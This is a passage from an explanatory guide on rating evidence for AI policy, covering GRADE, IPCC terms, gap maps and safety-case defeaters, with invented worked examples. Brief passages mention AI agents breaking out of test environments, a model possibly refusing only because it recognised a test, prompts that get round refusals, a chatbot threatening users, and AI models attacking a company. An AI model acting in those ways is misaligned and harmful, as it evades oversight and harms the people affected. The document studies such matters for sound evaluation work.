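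A citation can also support only one of the premises a recommendation needs, as with the proposed identity checks for users of hacking models. Bengio and colleagues report that the misuse of AI for scams is well documented, but this is not evidence that requiring watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) in synthetic speech would reduce that misuse.

### GRADE

Health researchers have a standard method for getting from evidence to advice, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a working group began developing it in 2000, and over 100 organisations now endorse it. Panels that use GRADE judge the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, whereas many older systems merged the two.

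The panel first defines the people concerned, the options and the outcomes that matter to them. It then rates the evidence for each outcome on four levels:

| Certainty | What the panel believes |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate |
| Low | The true effect might differ markedly from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs markedly from the estimate |

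Randomised trials start with a high rating. Non-randomised studies start with a low rating, because the groups they compare may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. The panel can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons or, less often, raise it for one of three others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason | What it means | How it could arise in AI |
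|---|---|---|
| Down: risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct | Graders knew which answers came from the "safe" model |
| Down: imprecision | The decision would change between one end of the confidence interval and the other | A trial had 30 participants |
| Down: inconsistency | Studies disagree | A safeguard works in one laboratory's tests and fails in another's |
| Down: indirectness | The people, option or outcome differ from those in the recommendation | The tests used last year's model |
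| Down: publication bias | Some results are probably missing | A developer published only the tests its model passed |
| Up: large effect | The effect is too big for bias to explain easily | Break-ins fall by 90% after a change |
| Up: dose-response | More of the remedy brings more of the effect | Each extra layer of filtering cuts misuse further |
| Up: opposing confounders | The remaining differences between groups would hide the effect | The riskiest customers got the safeguard and still had fewer incidents |

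The overall certainty rating is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. If a panel has excellent evidence on a remedy's benefits but poor evidence on a critical harm, the overall certainty is low.

The panel uses an evidence-to-decision framework to settle the recommendation. *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* lists the main criteria as the priority of the problem, the balance of good and bad effects, the certainty of the evidence, people's values, the resources needed, equity, acceptability and feasibility. In *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework*, Moberg, Oxman and colleagues (2018) adapted the framework for decisions about health systems and public health. These decisions are the closest to AI policy because they affect whole populations.

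A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the option. A weak, or conditional, recommendation means that their choices would vary. The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation* uses "We recommend" for strong recommendations and "We suggest" for weak ones, so readers can tell the strength from the wording.

Panels generally make strong recommendations only when the evidence has high or moderate certainty, as Guyatt (2025) explains in *Core GRADE 7*. There are five recognised exceptions, which MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes as situations where a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of a set of national guidelines, found 57 strong recommendations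 that fitted one of the exceptions. In 36 of them the situation was life-threatening or catastrophic, and in 14 the benefit was uncertain and the harm certain. None relied on the exception for options that might cause catastrophic harm. That exception is the closest to many arguments about advanced AI, so medicine offers little experience of using the one most relevant to them.

### The IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms

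The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, can't run a controlled trial on the global climate. Its authors follow rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The note appeared the same year as an independent review of the IPCC, which followed an embarrassing error about Himalayan glaciers.

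The rules keep two scales apart. *Confidence* is a judgement about how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and from these they choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. *Likelihood* is a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
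| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"High confidence" doesn't correspond to a percentage. Authors who have no idea whether something will happen may not write "about as likely as not", because that phrase means a probability near one half. Instead, they report the state of the evidence and the level of agreement. They should give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence in it is high or very high.

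Each key finding needs a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. It works as an evidence link for a whole body of research, so a reader who doubts a line in the summary can find the reasoning behind that line.

Groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so the note suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. It also advises authors to report improbable outcomes that would do great damage, and to rate the parts of a conditional finding separately. For example, a panel on AI could have low confidence that models will soon be able to copy themselves across the internet, but high confidence that such copies would be hard to remove.

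*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* finds that the IPCC's rules are hard to apply and that, in practice, confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a transparent, repeatable process. GRADE has a similar but milder problem, since two careful people can rate the same evidence differently. Both methods are still better than an unexplained "studies show", because a critic can point to the particular judgement that looks wrong.

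### What carries over to AI

AI has no established equivalent of either system. The International AI Safety Report selects sources based on its writers' judgement of their originality, impact and openness about methods, and doesn't require them to be peer-reviewed, as Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*.

GRADE's starting levels don't transfer well to AI. Randomised trials of AI safeguards are rare, so most comparisons would start at low certainty. Many benchmark results wouldn't fit because they measure what a model can do and don't compare courses of action. Under GRADE, low certainty normally leads to a conditional recommendation, so a government can still act on it. A government that required at least moderate certainty would hardly ever act on AI.

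As an exception to the starting levels, a study with no comparison group can give high certainty about a harm that occurs only in people who receive the treatment, although such studies usually end at very low certainty. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. The study found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000, and it needed no control group because bowels so rarely perforate on their own. Similarly, good records of AI agents that broke out of their test environments can establish that this happens and how often, because these breakouts could not occur without the agents.

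Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about drugs. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone far beyond that. In GRADE's terms, evidence about older models is indirect evidence about current ones, and it becomes less direct with every release. A rating of evidence about AI therefore needs the model version, a date and a condition under which the rating lapses.

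The IPCC's measure of agreement has a different problem because AI researchers have no established way of reaching agreement. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, provide one, though he wrote before the UN formed its own scientific panel on AI. IPCC authors meet repeatedly, seek reasoned agreement instead of voting, and record dissent, but they produced only six full assessments in 37 years. An AI panel could also meet repeatedly and record dissent, but it would have to publish on single questions within months.

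### Grading an invented recommendation

Suppose a think tank drafts this sentence: "Research proves that answer filters stop amateurs from getting help with biological weapons, so governments must make every developer install one." An answer filter is a second AI model that reads the first model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

The think tank has two studies. In the first, a randomised trial, 120 volunteers with no training in biology used an AI model to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. Of the 60 without the filter, 18 succeeded (30%), compared with 9 of the 60 with it (15%). In the second, auditors took a random sample of 5,000 legitimate biology questions from a developer's live service and found that the filter had blocked 150 of them (3%).

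To define the question, the panel compares the same model with and without a filter, as used by novices on public chat services. It treats dangerous successes by novices and blocked questions from honest users as the critical outcomes. It also decides what it wants to be certain of, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the target of the rating. Here the target is a reduction in dangerous successes of at least 5 percentage points, because the panel thinks a smaller one wouldn't justify the trouble.

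**Rate the benefit.** The trial showed a reduction of 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of:

*15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/60 + 0.15 × 0.85/60) × 100 ≈ 15 ± 14.7 points*

The true reduction could therefore plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 29.7 points.

| Consideration | What the panel finds | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | A randomised trial | High |
| Risk of bias | Graders didn't know who had the filter, and every volunteer finished | High |
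| Imprecision | The interval includes reductions too small to matter | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | There is only one trial, so nothing contradicts it | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The task was a stand-in, and the developer has since replaced the model | Low |
| Publication bias | A public body paid for the trial and published the plan beforehand | Low |

A stricter panel could lower the rating by two levels for indirectness, to very low, because volunteers with a harmless task may behave nothing like determined attackers.

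As with the colonoscopies, the audit can measure harm without a control group, because only the filter can cause its false alarms. The sample was random, large and recent, so certainty is high that this filter blocks about 3% of legitimate questions on this service.

**Combine them and choose the words.** Both outcomes are critical, so the lower rating applies and overall certainty is low. If the benefits clearly outweighed the costs, the wording would change with certainty as follows:

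| Overall certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | "We recommend that governments require the filter. It reduces novices' success." |
| Moderate | "We recommend that governments require the filter. It probably reduces novices' success." |
| Low | "We suggest that governments require the filter. It may reduce novices' success." |
| Very low | "We suggest using the filter only in trials for now. We don't know whether it reduces novices' success." |

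The scope has to shrink too, because the draft covers "every developer" and the evidence concerns models that can help with advanced biology. The final version could read:

> We suggest that governments require answer filters on public models that can help novices with advanced laboratory work (low certainty). In one trial of 120 people, a filter halved success at a stand-in task, but the trial used an older model. The filter also blocks about 3% of legitimate questions, which we accept because we give more weight to preventing rare mass harm. We suggest reviewing this advice after the next trial, or by June 2027.

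The panel might still use the low-regret test to justify saying "We recommend". If filters turned out to be useless, governments would have spent some money and inconvenienced some biologists, while a missing filter could lead to many deaths. The argument is reasonable, though in medicine the test usually applies to a patient who is already in danger, and here the danger itself is uncertain. The argument also assumes that an unnecessary remedy would do little harm. A ban on all models with biology skills would rest on the same evidence about the threat, but the panel would have much more to regret if it were wrong.

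### How much evidence to demand before acting

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The evidence is now robust for cyberattacks and AI-generated media, but for some future risks it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report therefore sets out what researchers know and lists the gaps for each risk.

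The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), pointed to two ways of easing the dilemma. Early warning systems trigger predetermined measures when new evidence of a risk appears. Other schemes require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so missing evidence delays the release instead of the safeguard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but considers waiting for proof unacceptable where the harm would be severe. It plans to work on some risks now and put off others until there is more evidence about the AI capabilities they would require.

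#### The case for a high standard

Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers argued in the journal *Science* in July 2025 that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want evidence to be credible and useful for decisions, so they emphasise *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a would-be attacker can find the same instructions in a library, restricting the model achieves little, and tighter controls on the sale of biological materials might protect people better. Such controls would also help against attackers who never use AI.

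The argument is strongest for rules that are burdensome and hard to reverse. Such a rule can use up political will and enforcement staff, and it can stay in force long after the technology has changed. If it targets the wrong cause, the public bears the burden and isn't protected.

The group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to block action, and it did not advise governments to wait. It recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also favoured if-then protocols, in which governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. People can agree on these responses even if they disagree about whether a danger will appear in two years or twenty.

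#### The case against too high a bar

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in February 2025, five months before the *Science* article. They criticised a 2024 online article in which 17 authors, including Bommasani, said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They also objected that five of those authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. The *Science* article does list its authors' company ties.

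They mainly argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the truth. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so subtle social harms get less attention than benchmark scores. Technology companies also fund much of the research. A disaster without precedent leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its next launch. A government that acts only on the strongest evidence will therefore repeatedly neglect certain kinds of risk, and gathering more evidence of the same kind won't correct this.

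Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, before California's SB 53, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the UK and the United States one each.

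Some object that these measures burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones. Others fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

#### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on most of what governments should do first. Both want outside testing, disclosure, incident reports and protection for independent researchers, and neither makes these conditional on proof of harm. The *Science* article does not support postponing transparency rules.

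They differ more on substantive rules against dangers that nobody has yet observed. A strict test of marginal risk is hard to pass in advance, because the comparison needs data on a harm that hasn't occurred. Casper and colleagues don't say how much evidence would justify such a rule. Their historical cases can't settle this, because tobacco and climate change are alarms that proved correct. To judge how often early action is worthwhile, a reader would also need to know about false alarms and the downsides of acting on them.

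Their claim that process rules often have no substantial downside also needs evidence. A reporting rule takes up companies' time, and it produces useful evidence only if someone checks the reports.

The low-regret test can set a separate standard of evidence for each measure. Weak evidence can justify requiring incident reports, because a government can repeal the requirement next year with little lasting harm. A long ban on a type of model needs much stronger evidence, unless the threatened harm is so large and irreversible that waiting would be riskier than imposing the ban. How large the harm must be is a value judgement, and a document that recommends such a ban should state that judgement.

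### Who brings evidence to US regulators

Officials can consider only the evidence they receive. US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments on a planned rule and take them into account. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied these comments to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

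The researchers identified 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that led to a government response. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, files they couldn't read, and comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the citations. When they tested it on 101 comments that people had labelled by hand, about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations. They sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and sorted the commenters into six types.

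A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table compares the other groups with businesses, after adjusting for length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
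| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

Businesses cited websites far more than any other kind of source. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal and government sources instead. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave their associations to argue in the terms agencies use. They conclude that the comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through superior information, though companies also make their case through lobbyists, the press and testimony to Congress.

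Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 58% were to work that had passed peer review by the date of the comment, and 42% were to preprints, which researchers post before review. The share of preprints didn't differ reliably between groups. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 (44%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest were probably too recent. Preprint status isn't one of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating. An official should look for the flaws that peer review might have caught, which published papers can have too.

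These numbers measure how much commenters cite, not how well they support their claims. The researchers didn't examine what each citation was for, so a comment with 20 irrelevant references counts for more than one with two decisive ones. The website category also combines company blogs with technical reports. Citation counts can't show motives, so Tran and colleagues go further than their data when they call businesses' sparse citations clear evidence of advocacy and suggest that industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic.

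The findings on self-citation are more useful to an official reviewing many comments. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them, including civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations, made 55% of all the self-citations. Citing one's own work can be proper, since the organisation may have run the only study. But it raises the question of what GRADE calls publication bias, and the official can ask these commenters what else they tested and whether anyone independent has found the same result.

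## Finding and flagging gaps in the evidence

An evidence gap is a question that a document's conclusions depend on but the available evidence doesn't settle. Writers often acknowledge these gaps by writing "more research is needed", which doesn't tell the reader what is missing or which conclusion to doubt. Medical guidelines have the same weakness. Robinson (2021), in *Systematic methods to identify evidence gaps*, reported on 62 gaps in five guidelines. The guidelines specified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome for only one of these gaps. They stated the outcome for just 16% and the comparison for 7%.

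### What "insufficient evidence" can mean

Evidence can fall short in at least six ways: nobody has looked, someone looked and found no effect, the studies conflict, the studies are weak, the studies answer a different question, or someone has the evidence and is withholding it. Writers often use one phrase for several of these. *Improving the Utility of Evidence Synthesis for Decision Makers in the Face of Insufficient Evidence* (Murad, Chang and colleagues, 2021) examined 43 medical reviews and found that "insufficient" covered both questions with no studies and questions whose studies couldn't support an estimate. It recommends writing "no studies" when there are none, and otherwise adding the main reason, as in "insufficient because of imprecision".

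The most damaging mistake is to say a study showed there is no effect when it only failed to find one. Suppose 40 novices plan a laboratory procedure with an AI model and 40 others have only a web search. Eight succeed with the model (20%) and six without it (15%). The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 22. This is not statistically significant, but the model could still more than double the success rate. If the study had 2,000 people in each group and success rates of 15.5% with the model and 15% without it, the interval would run from about −2 to 3 points. That would rule out a big effect for these people and this task, which the smaller study can't do.

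According to Bengio and colleagues, early studies of whether AI helps novices with tasks related to biological weapons found little or no effect. The samples were small and possibly unrepresentative, and the models soon went out of date. In a later study, which Anthropic published in a system card, models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. Anyone who had taken the early results as proof that AI doesn't help would have been unprepared for the later result.

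The same caution applies to a whole review. The Community Guide's *Evidence Gaps*, which explains the findings of a US public health task force, points out that a finding of insufficient evidence does not mean a programme doesn't work.

### Recording why a gap exists

In a 2011 project for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Robinson and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University developed a framework for describing gaps in evidence. They had contacted 76 organisations that review evidence and found no standard process for identifying gaps, according to NCCMT's *Framework for identifying research gaps* (2012), a summary from a Canadian public health centre.

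A reviewer who uses the framework first chooses which of four reasons prevents a conclusion: the information is insufficient or imprecise, the information is biased, the results are inconsistent or their consistency is unknown, or the information is of the wrong kind. These correspond closely to GRADE's reasons for lowering a certainty rating, so a panel that has already rated its evidence with GRADE can reuse much of that assessment. The table applies the four reasons to the six situations, using invented wording.

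| Situation | AHRQ reason | Clear wording | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | Insufficient information | "We found no studies" | A first study or, until then, indirect evidence labelled as such |
| Someone found no effect | Imprecise information, if the interval is wide | "The study was too small to tell" | A larger study, or nothing if the interval is already narrow |
| Studies conflict | Inconsistent results | "Two studies found a benefit and two found none" | A comparison of how the studies differ, then a test of that difference |
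| Studies are weak | Biased information | "Graders knew which model had the filter" | A better design |
| Studies answer a different question | Information of the wrong kind | "The tests used the previous model" | A test of the right model, people or outcome, or a narrower claim |
| Someone is withholding evidence | No exact match | "The developer has logs that it hasn't released" | Access for an assessor |

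The reason for a gap matters because the wrong remedy wastes money. To halve the width of a confidence interval, researchers need about four times as many participants. But if graders who know which model has the filter inflate its benefit by 5 points, a study four times the size will still overstate the benefit by 5 points, and the narrower interval may make readers trust the wrong estimate more.

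When a company has withheld evidence, the quickest solution may be to obtain the existing data. A reviewer could miss this by classifying the evidence as biased information, on the grounds that a company may publish only its flattering results, because that classification would suggest a new study. In a medical example from Murad and colleagues, reviewers of a treatment for a rare aneurysm found only six small published series, with 158 patients in total. They then added 37 more patients (23%) by searching the Mayo Clinic's own records. The AI equivalent would be developers' records of attempted misuse. Such records need care, because Murad and colleagues warn that unpublished data haven't been peer reviewed and can be biased.

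A single study can also leave a gap. Under GRADE, the panel in the filter example didn't lower its rating for inconsistency, because nothing contradicted the only trial. Under the AHRQ framework, a reviewer in the same situation can record consistency as unknown, which shows that someone else needs to repeat the trial.

After choosing a reason, the reviewer describes the missing information under five headings, known as PICOS: population, intervention, comparison, outcomes and setting. "We don't know whether AI helps attackers" could become a question that someone could design a study to answer: "Do people with no laboratory training (population), working alone at home (setting), complete more procedures (outcome) using the current model without safeguards (intervention) than using a web search (comparison)?"

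In *Framework for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Review*, Robinson, Akinyede and colleagues (2013) applied the framework to 50 medical reviews and recorded about 600 gaps, roughly 12 per review. Robinson's later summary lists insufficient information as the most common reason for the gaps, followed by inconsistency, the wrong kind of information and bias. Users had trouble deciding when to combine similar gaps. In AI, for example, uncertainty about how ten models handle five kinds of misuse could count as one gap or 50. Applying the framework to a finished review was also difficult, so it makes sense to record gaps while reading the studies. Robinson and colleagues left open whether the framework's benefits justify the work.

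### Three ways to find gaps

#### Empty cells in a claim table

Many gaps are visible in the claim records. If the evidence source field is empty, the author may have had no evidence or may have withheld it. If the model version is missing, a reader can't tell whether the test was run on the released model. If the checker can't complete the sentence "This evidence supports the claim because...", the evidence probably relates to a different question.

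Reading down the table's columns as well as along its rows helps reveal gaps shared by many claims. A model version missing for one claim could be an oversight, but if it is missing for all 40, perhaps nobody compared the tested models with the released ones.

This method finds missing evidence only for claims that somebody wrote down. If a system card makes no claim about spyware, the table has no empty cell for spyware, even if the card's conclusion covers all malware.

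#### Evidence gap maps

An evidence gap map shows where studies exist across a whole subject. The rows usually list possible measures, and the columns list the outcomes people care about. Each cell contains the number of studies, often with a colour to show their quality. This invented map covers studies published between January 2024 and September 2026.

| Safeguard | Fewer harmful answers in tests | Less misuse in the real world | Honest users wrongly blocked |
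|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | 22 | 0 | 9 |
| Answer filters | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Monitoring of accounts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity checks | Not applicable | 0 | 1 |

The column on real-world misuse is nearly empty, although it matters most to the public. Researchers in this invented field have studied what they can test in a laboratory. A government that wants to require answer filters would see from the map that there are 14 studies on whether filters work in tests, but only one on whether they reduce misuse.

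A zero means that the search found no study that fitted the map's rules. It doesn't mean that the safeguard fails, or even that nobody has studied it. The search may have covered only studies in English, a company may have an unpublished study, or the mapmakers may have missed something. If they find 80% of relevant studies, a cell that should contain one study will look empty 20% of the time, and one that should contain two will look empty 4% of the time (0.2²). Before calling a cell a gap, they should search again for that cell alone.

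Some empty cells in the map don't need filling. Identity checks don't change a model's answers, so the map has "not applicable" in that cell instead of a zero. There can also be gaps in the evidence where a cell has many studies. The 22 studies of refusal training could all be weak, contradict each other or concern models that nobody uses any more.

Counts of proposals show how often documents recommend a measure, but they can be mistaken for a map of gaps in the evidence. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 types. Testing and auditing accounted for 127, while the documents rarely mentioned ways to align models with human goals. The researchers warn that these frequencies don't necessarily reflect importance or use. The counts also don't measure effectiveness, since all 13 documents could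 recommend a measure that nobody has tested.

The team had hoped to rely heavily on AI assistants to extract the measures. The assistants missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented new ones, so the researchers checked the database by hand. Gap maps built with AI need a similar check, because missing a study makes the map show a gap that isn't there, and inventing one hides a real gap.

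#### Defeaters and assurance deficits

A safety case allows a more targeted search because it sets out what each conclusion rests on. The checker looks for defeaters, which can attack the evidence, the step from the evidence to the claim, or the claim itself. For the claim that a model reliably refuses requests for malware, with a 97% refusal rate as evidence, a checker might record these:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Status |
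|---|---|---|
| The grader counted some usable code as a refusal | The evidence | Answered: two experts regraded 100 answers and changed none |
| The model refused because it recognised the test | The step from evidence to claim | Open: nobody has measured refusals in ordinary use |
| Users have published prompts that get round the refusals | The claim | Partly answered: the developer blocked three such prompts but didn't test variations |

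Safety engineers call missing knowledge that lowers confidence in a claim an *assurance deficit*. Both the open defeater and the partly answered one are signs of an assurance deficit. The writer can collect the missing evidence, narrow the claim to the conditions tested, or accept the doubt and explain why the system is still safe enough. Deleting the defeater because it has no answer makes the case worse.

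Some claims in a safety case have no support. In GSN, writers mark such a claim as *undeveloped* by drawing a small diamond under it. Without the mark, a tidy diagram can make an unsupported claim look finished. A checker should also look for unsupported claims that lack the diamond, especially among assumptions, such as the side-claims in the cyber inability template.

Someone who has spent months building an argument is in a poor position to see how it could fail, so someone else should lead the search for defeaters. Even then, answering many defeaters shows only that the case withstands the objections people thought of.

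### A template for a gap statement

Finding a gap is of little use if the description is too vague to act on. When the National Academies published *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* in 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, had declared the evidence insufficient on at least part of 53 of its 86 topics. An official at the National Institutes of Health complained to the report's committee that the task force's descriptions of gaps were vague and scattered. As an example, he cited a sentence that called for high-quality studies on the potential harms of screening and treatment.

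The committee attached gaps to particular links in the task force's reasoning. One link runs from screening to early detection, another from early treatment to fewer deaths, and others to possible harms. Readers can then see where in the argument a study is missing and which recommendation might change. For example, the task force had just proposed changing its advice on aspirin for preventing heart disease from selective use to no use for some groups.

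A gap statement for AI documents can follow the same principle in five parts:

1. **The question.** Name the people, model or safeguard, comparison, outcome and setting, as far as they apply.
2. **The search.** State where you looked, for what, and on which date. Without this, a reader can't distinguish a gap in the field from a gap in your reading.
3. **The reason.** Choose one of the six situations, or more if several prevent a conclusion.
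4. **The conclusion that depends on it.** Identify the sentence, and state how it would change if the answer went the other way.
5. **What would close it.** Describe a result that would settle the question, and who could obtain it.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* contains a sentence that could use this treatment. It notes that "important evidence gaps" remain about how well technical safeguards work in the real world. The writers add a cause, which is that rapid development makes realistic tests and systematic data collection difficult. But they don't name a particular safeguard or question, or connect the gaps to a conclusion. One conclusion elsewhere in the update is that layers of flawed safeguards can protect much better than a single one. A gap statement for that conclusion might look like this, with an invented search:

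We don't know how often an answer filter on a public chat service catches the harmful answers that a model gives despite its refusal training. On 3 November 2025, we searched two research databases and six developers' system cards for tests of both layers, refusal training and the filter, on real users' requests. We found none. The studies we found used requests that researchers wrote, so they don't answer this question. Developers may have suitable logs that they haven't released. This gap affects our conclusion that "layered safeguards protect much better than a single one." If both layers usually miss the same requests, we would withdraw that conclusion for misuse through chat. An independent assessor could close the gap by running both layers on 1,000 harmful requests from real users and reporting how many get past each layer and past both.

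If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 1% of requests get past both (0.1 × 0.1), so the second layer stops nine-tenths of what the first misses. If they fail on exactly the same requests, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing. The existing figures for each layer are consistent with both cases. In a test of both layers on the same 1,000 harmful requests, about 100 would get past the first, which is enough to estimate the second layer's success rate on those requests to within about 10 percentage points.

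This is far longer than the original sentence, so writers should use the full template only for gaps that could change a main conclusion. A table with one line per gap is enough for the others.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles gaps

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is a useful model because each chapter on a risk has a passage headed "Evidence gaps". Readers can easily find the gaps, which addresses half of the complaint about the US task force. The passages on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons show how specific the descriptions of gaps are.

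| Part of the template | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Two broad ones: how capable models are, and how much AI has affected attacks | How to get from models' demonstrated abilities to an estimate of risk |
| Search and date | Not given | Not given |
| Reason | Detailed | Detailed, with several reasons together |
| Conclusion that depends on it | Not named | Partly: tests may under- or overestimate the risk |
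| What would close it | Not given | Not given |

Both passages are strongest in explaining why the evidence is doubtful. In the one on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues also explain which way each problem skews the evidence. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, or understate it if testers use poor methods. Outside testers have reportedly gotten some models to show more hacking ability than developers measured before release. Evidence about real attacks comes mainly from incident reports and security companies' intelligence, and a rise in attacks could have causes other than AI.

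The passage doesn't connect these doubts to the chapter's conclusions, though a reader can. A table in the same chapter rates AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but as probably secondary to other factors in data theft. Problems with attribution affect both ratings. The writers could have used a gap statement to explain why they were still confident about phishing.

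The passage on weapons is more specific but combines problems that need different remedies. Few studies measure how AI affects actual weapons development, and chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. Both gaps require new studies. Some developers withhold sensitive results, so researchers need secure access to them. Most evaluations cover one tool at a time, but an attacker might combine several, so researchers need to test whole workflows. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who are already skilled, and a trial could compare the two groups.

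Elsewhere in the chapter, the writers call for larger studies to confirm that AI helps more than the internet alone. They also explain that some gaps will be hard to close because research on real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers often substitute harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Unlike the other two, the chapter on reliability also names work under way to fill its gaps, including NIST's evaluations of the risk that attackers hijack AI agents.

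Such statements also need dates. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported general-purpose AI systems carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face five months later. Repeating the February sentence without its date would now mislead people.

#### What the asterisks mean

The report also marks sources in which industry has a stake. According to a note at the head of the reference list, an asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the paper or that more than half of its authors work for one.

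In the section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 different sources (22%) have an asterisk. This share understates their influence because the writers cite one of them, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, in eight places. It is the only source they give for the study in which unprotected models substantially helped people with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. The asterisk should prompt a reader to ask whether anyone independent has repeated that study.

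The share is much higher in the table of cyberattack trends, where 11 of 14 sources have an asterisk. The gap passage on cyberattacks covers the difficulty of attribution, but it leaves out that much of the evidence comes from companies, some of which sell protection against the attacks they describe.

A source marked with an asterisk may still be correct. Companies often have the only data on their own models, and Anthropic's finding is unflattering to its product. The rule covers publishers and authors but not funding, so an unmarked source may not be independent. A university paper that an AI company paid for would have no asterisk, and neither would one with exactly half its authors from industry. A writer who copies the system could add a second symbol for funding.

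### When gaps become a shield or an excuse

Admitting a gap can protect the writer more than it informs the reader. Suppose a system card concludes that a model is safe to release and adds, 80 pages later, "Our tests may not capture all forms of misuse." That is true of every test and doesn't weaken the conclusion, but the developer can cite it as a warning if something goes wrong.

A gap in the evidence is harder to ignore when the developer states which conclusion it affects. If the developer has to write "We have not tested long conversations, and our conclusion that the model is safe to release depends on how it behaves in them", it has to defend the release, run the test or narrow the conclusion.

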